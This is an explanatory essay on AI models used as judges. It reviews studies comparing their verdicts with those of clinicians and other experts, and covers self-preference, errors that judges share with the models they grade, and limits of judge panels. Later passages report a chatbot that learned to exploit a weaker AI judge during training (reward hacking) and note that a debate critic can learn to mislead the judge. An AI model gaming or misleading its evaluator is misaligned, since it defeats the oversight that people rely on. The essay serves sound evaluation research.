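An AI judge is a model that compares responses in place of a person. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of AI answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. When instructed to act as an expert, it agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

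Without the instruction to act as an expert, the figures were 64% and 60%. GPT-4's overall preference figures are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with each of the 25 questions counting once. If so, the instruction changed the result on one question in each field.

GPT-4 agreed with non-experts more than with specialists, at 80% in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train such models mostly on non-experts' choices. The explanations GPT-4 and the specialists gave are consistent with their weighting criteria differently. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a client. But GPT-4 also failed to flag some harmful advice that the specialists noticed, which looks more like a missed fault than a difference in weighting.

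*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger comparison with newer models. It used 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. In blind comparisons, 149 physicians judged pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

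Physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five qualities, and the AI judges mostly did too. They differed on the other ranks. Feng and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average for random rankings. Four systems make six pairs, so five qualities give 30 pairs to put in order. If each reported tau is an average over the five qualities, it converts to a count:

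| AI judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 |
| All three combined | −0.07 | 14 |

A judge that ranked OpenEvidence first on every quality would get at least 15 pairs right, however it ranked the other systems. GPT-5.5 and the combined panel must therefore have ranked another system first on at least one quality.

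Some of the differences between the AI judges' and physicians' rankings are not clear errors. Physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate, so an AI judge that ranked them in the opposite order could be right. GPT-5.5's rankings are harder to defend because it strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness, while physicians placed those answers last on all five qualities.

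OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only about 1% of the physicians it contacted completed it. These are reasons for caution about its product's win, but they matter less for the comparison between physicians and AI judges, because both were given the same answers.

AI judges do better in some other tests. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. By the formula used earlier for the AI safety researchers, even a perfect judge would agree with an individual expert on only about 70% of pairs. GPT-5.5's score is close to that limit, though ten pairs are too few to establish much. GPT-5.5 and the experts might also have favoured the same irrelevant feature, such as length. In TASTE, by contrast,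 most models scored near chance on research proposals.

Close agreement between an AI judge's numerical scores and people's scores can be misleading. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, found that an AI judge's scores correlated better with people's scores than people's scores correlated with one another. But the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, which widened the spread of its scores and raised the correlation.

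### Errors that the judge and the chatbot share

A more serious problem arises when the AI judge makes the same factual error as the chatbot it is judging. If both learned an outdated drug dose from the same web pages, the judge will miss the error and rate the chatbot's answer above a competing answer that gives the current dose.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when AI models marked other models' answers. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. For example, if a chatbot is right 70% of the time and the judge shares half of its errors, the chatbot will seem to be right 85% of the time. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, so they would be least reliable for the newest and strongest systems.

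Adding more AI judges helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. Under the formula for correlated votes, those ten are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be worth fewer than five. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

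Training can make the problem worse, because a chatbot rewarded by an AI judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this happened quickly when a model trained on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. Adding a critic that argued against the model's answers kept the judge reliable throughout training. However, the researchers warn that a critic without limits can learn to mislead the judge instead.

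A critic also cannot raise a fact it doesn't have. If both sides of a debate are copies of one model, as in the studies by Rahman and Carro, and the model has no information about a drug's new safety warning, neither copy will mention it. The evaluator could then read a debate about two responses and still choose the dangerous one.

Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of trusted examples to measure their accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. For medicine doses, a pharmacist could write those examples and include recent changes in guidance that the models may have missed. The pharmacist should also check a sample of the pairs on which every AI judge agrees, as with pairs on which non-experts are unanimous.
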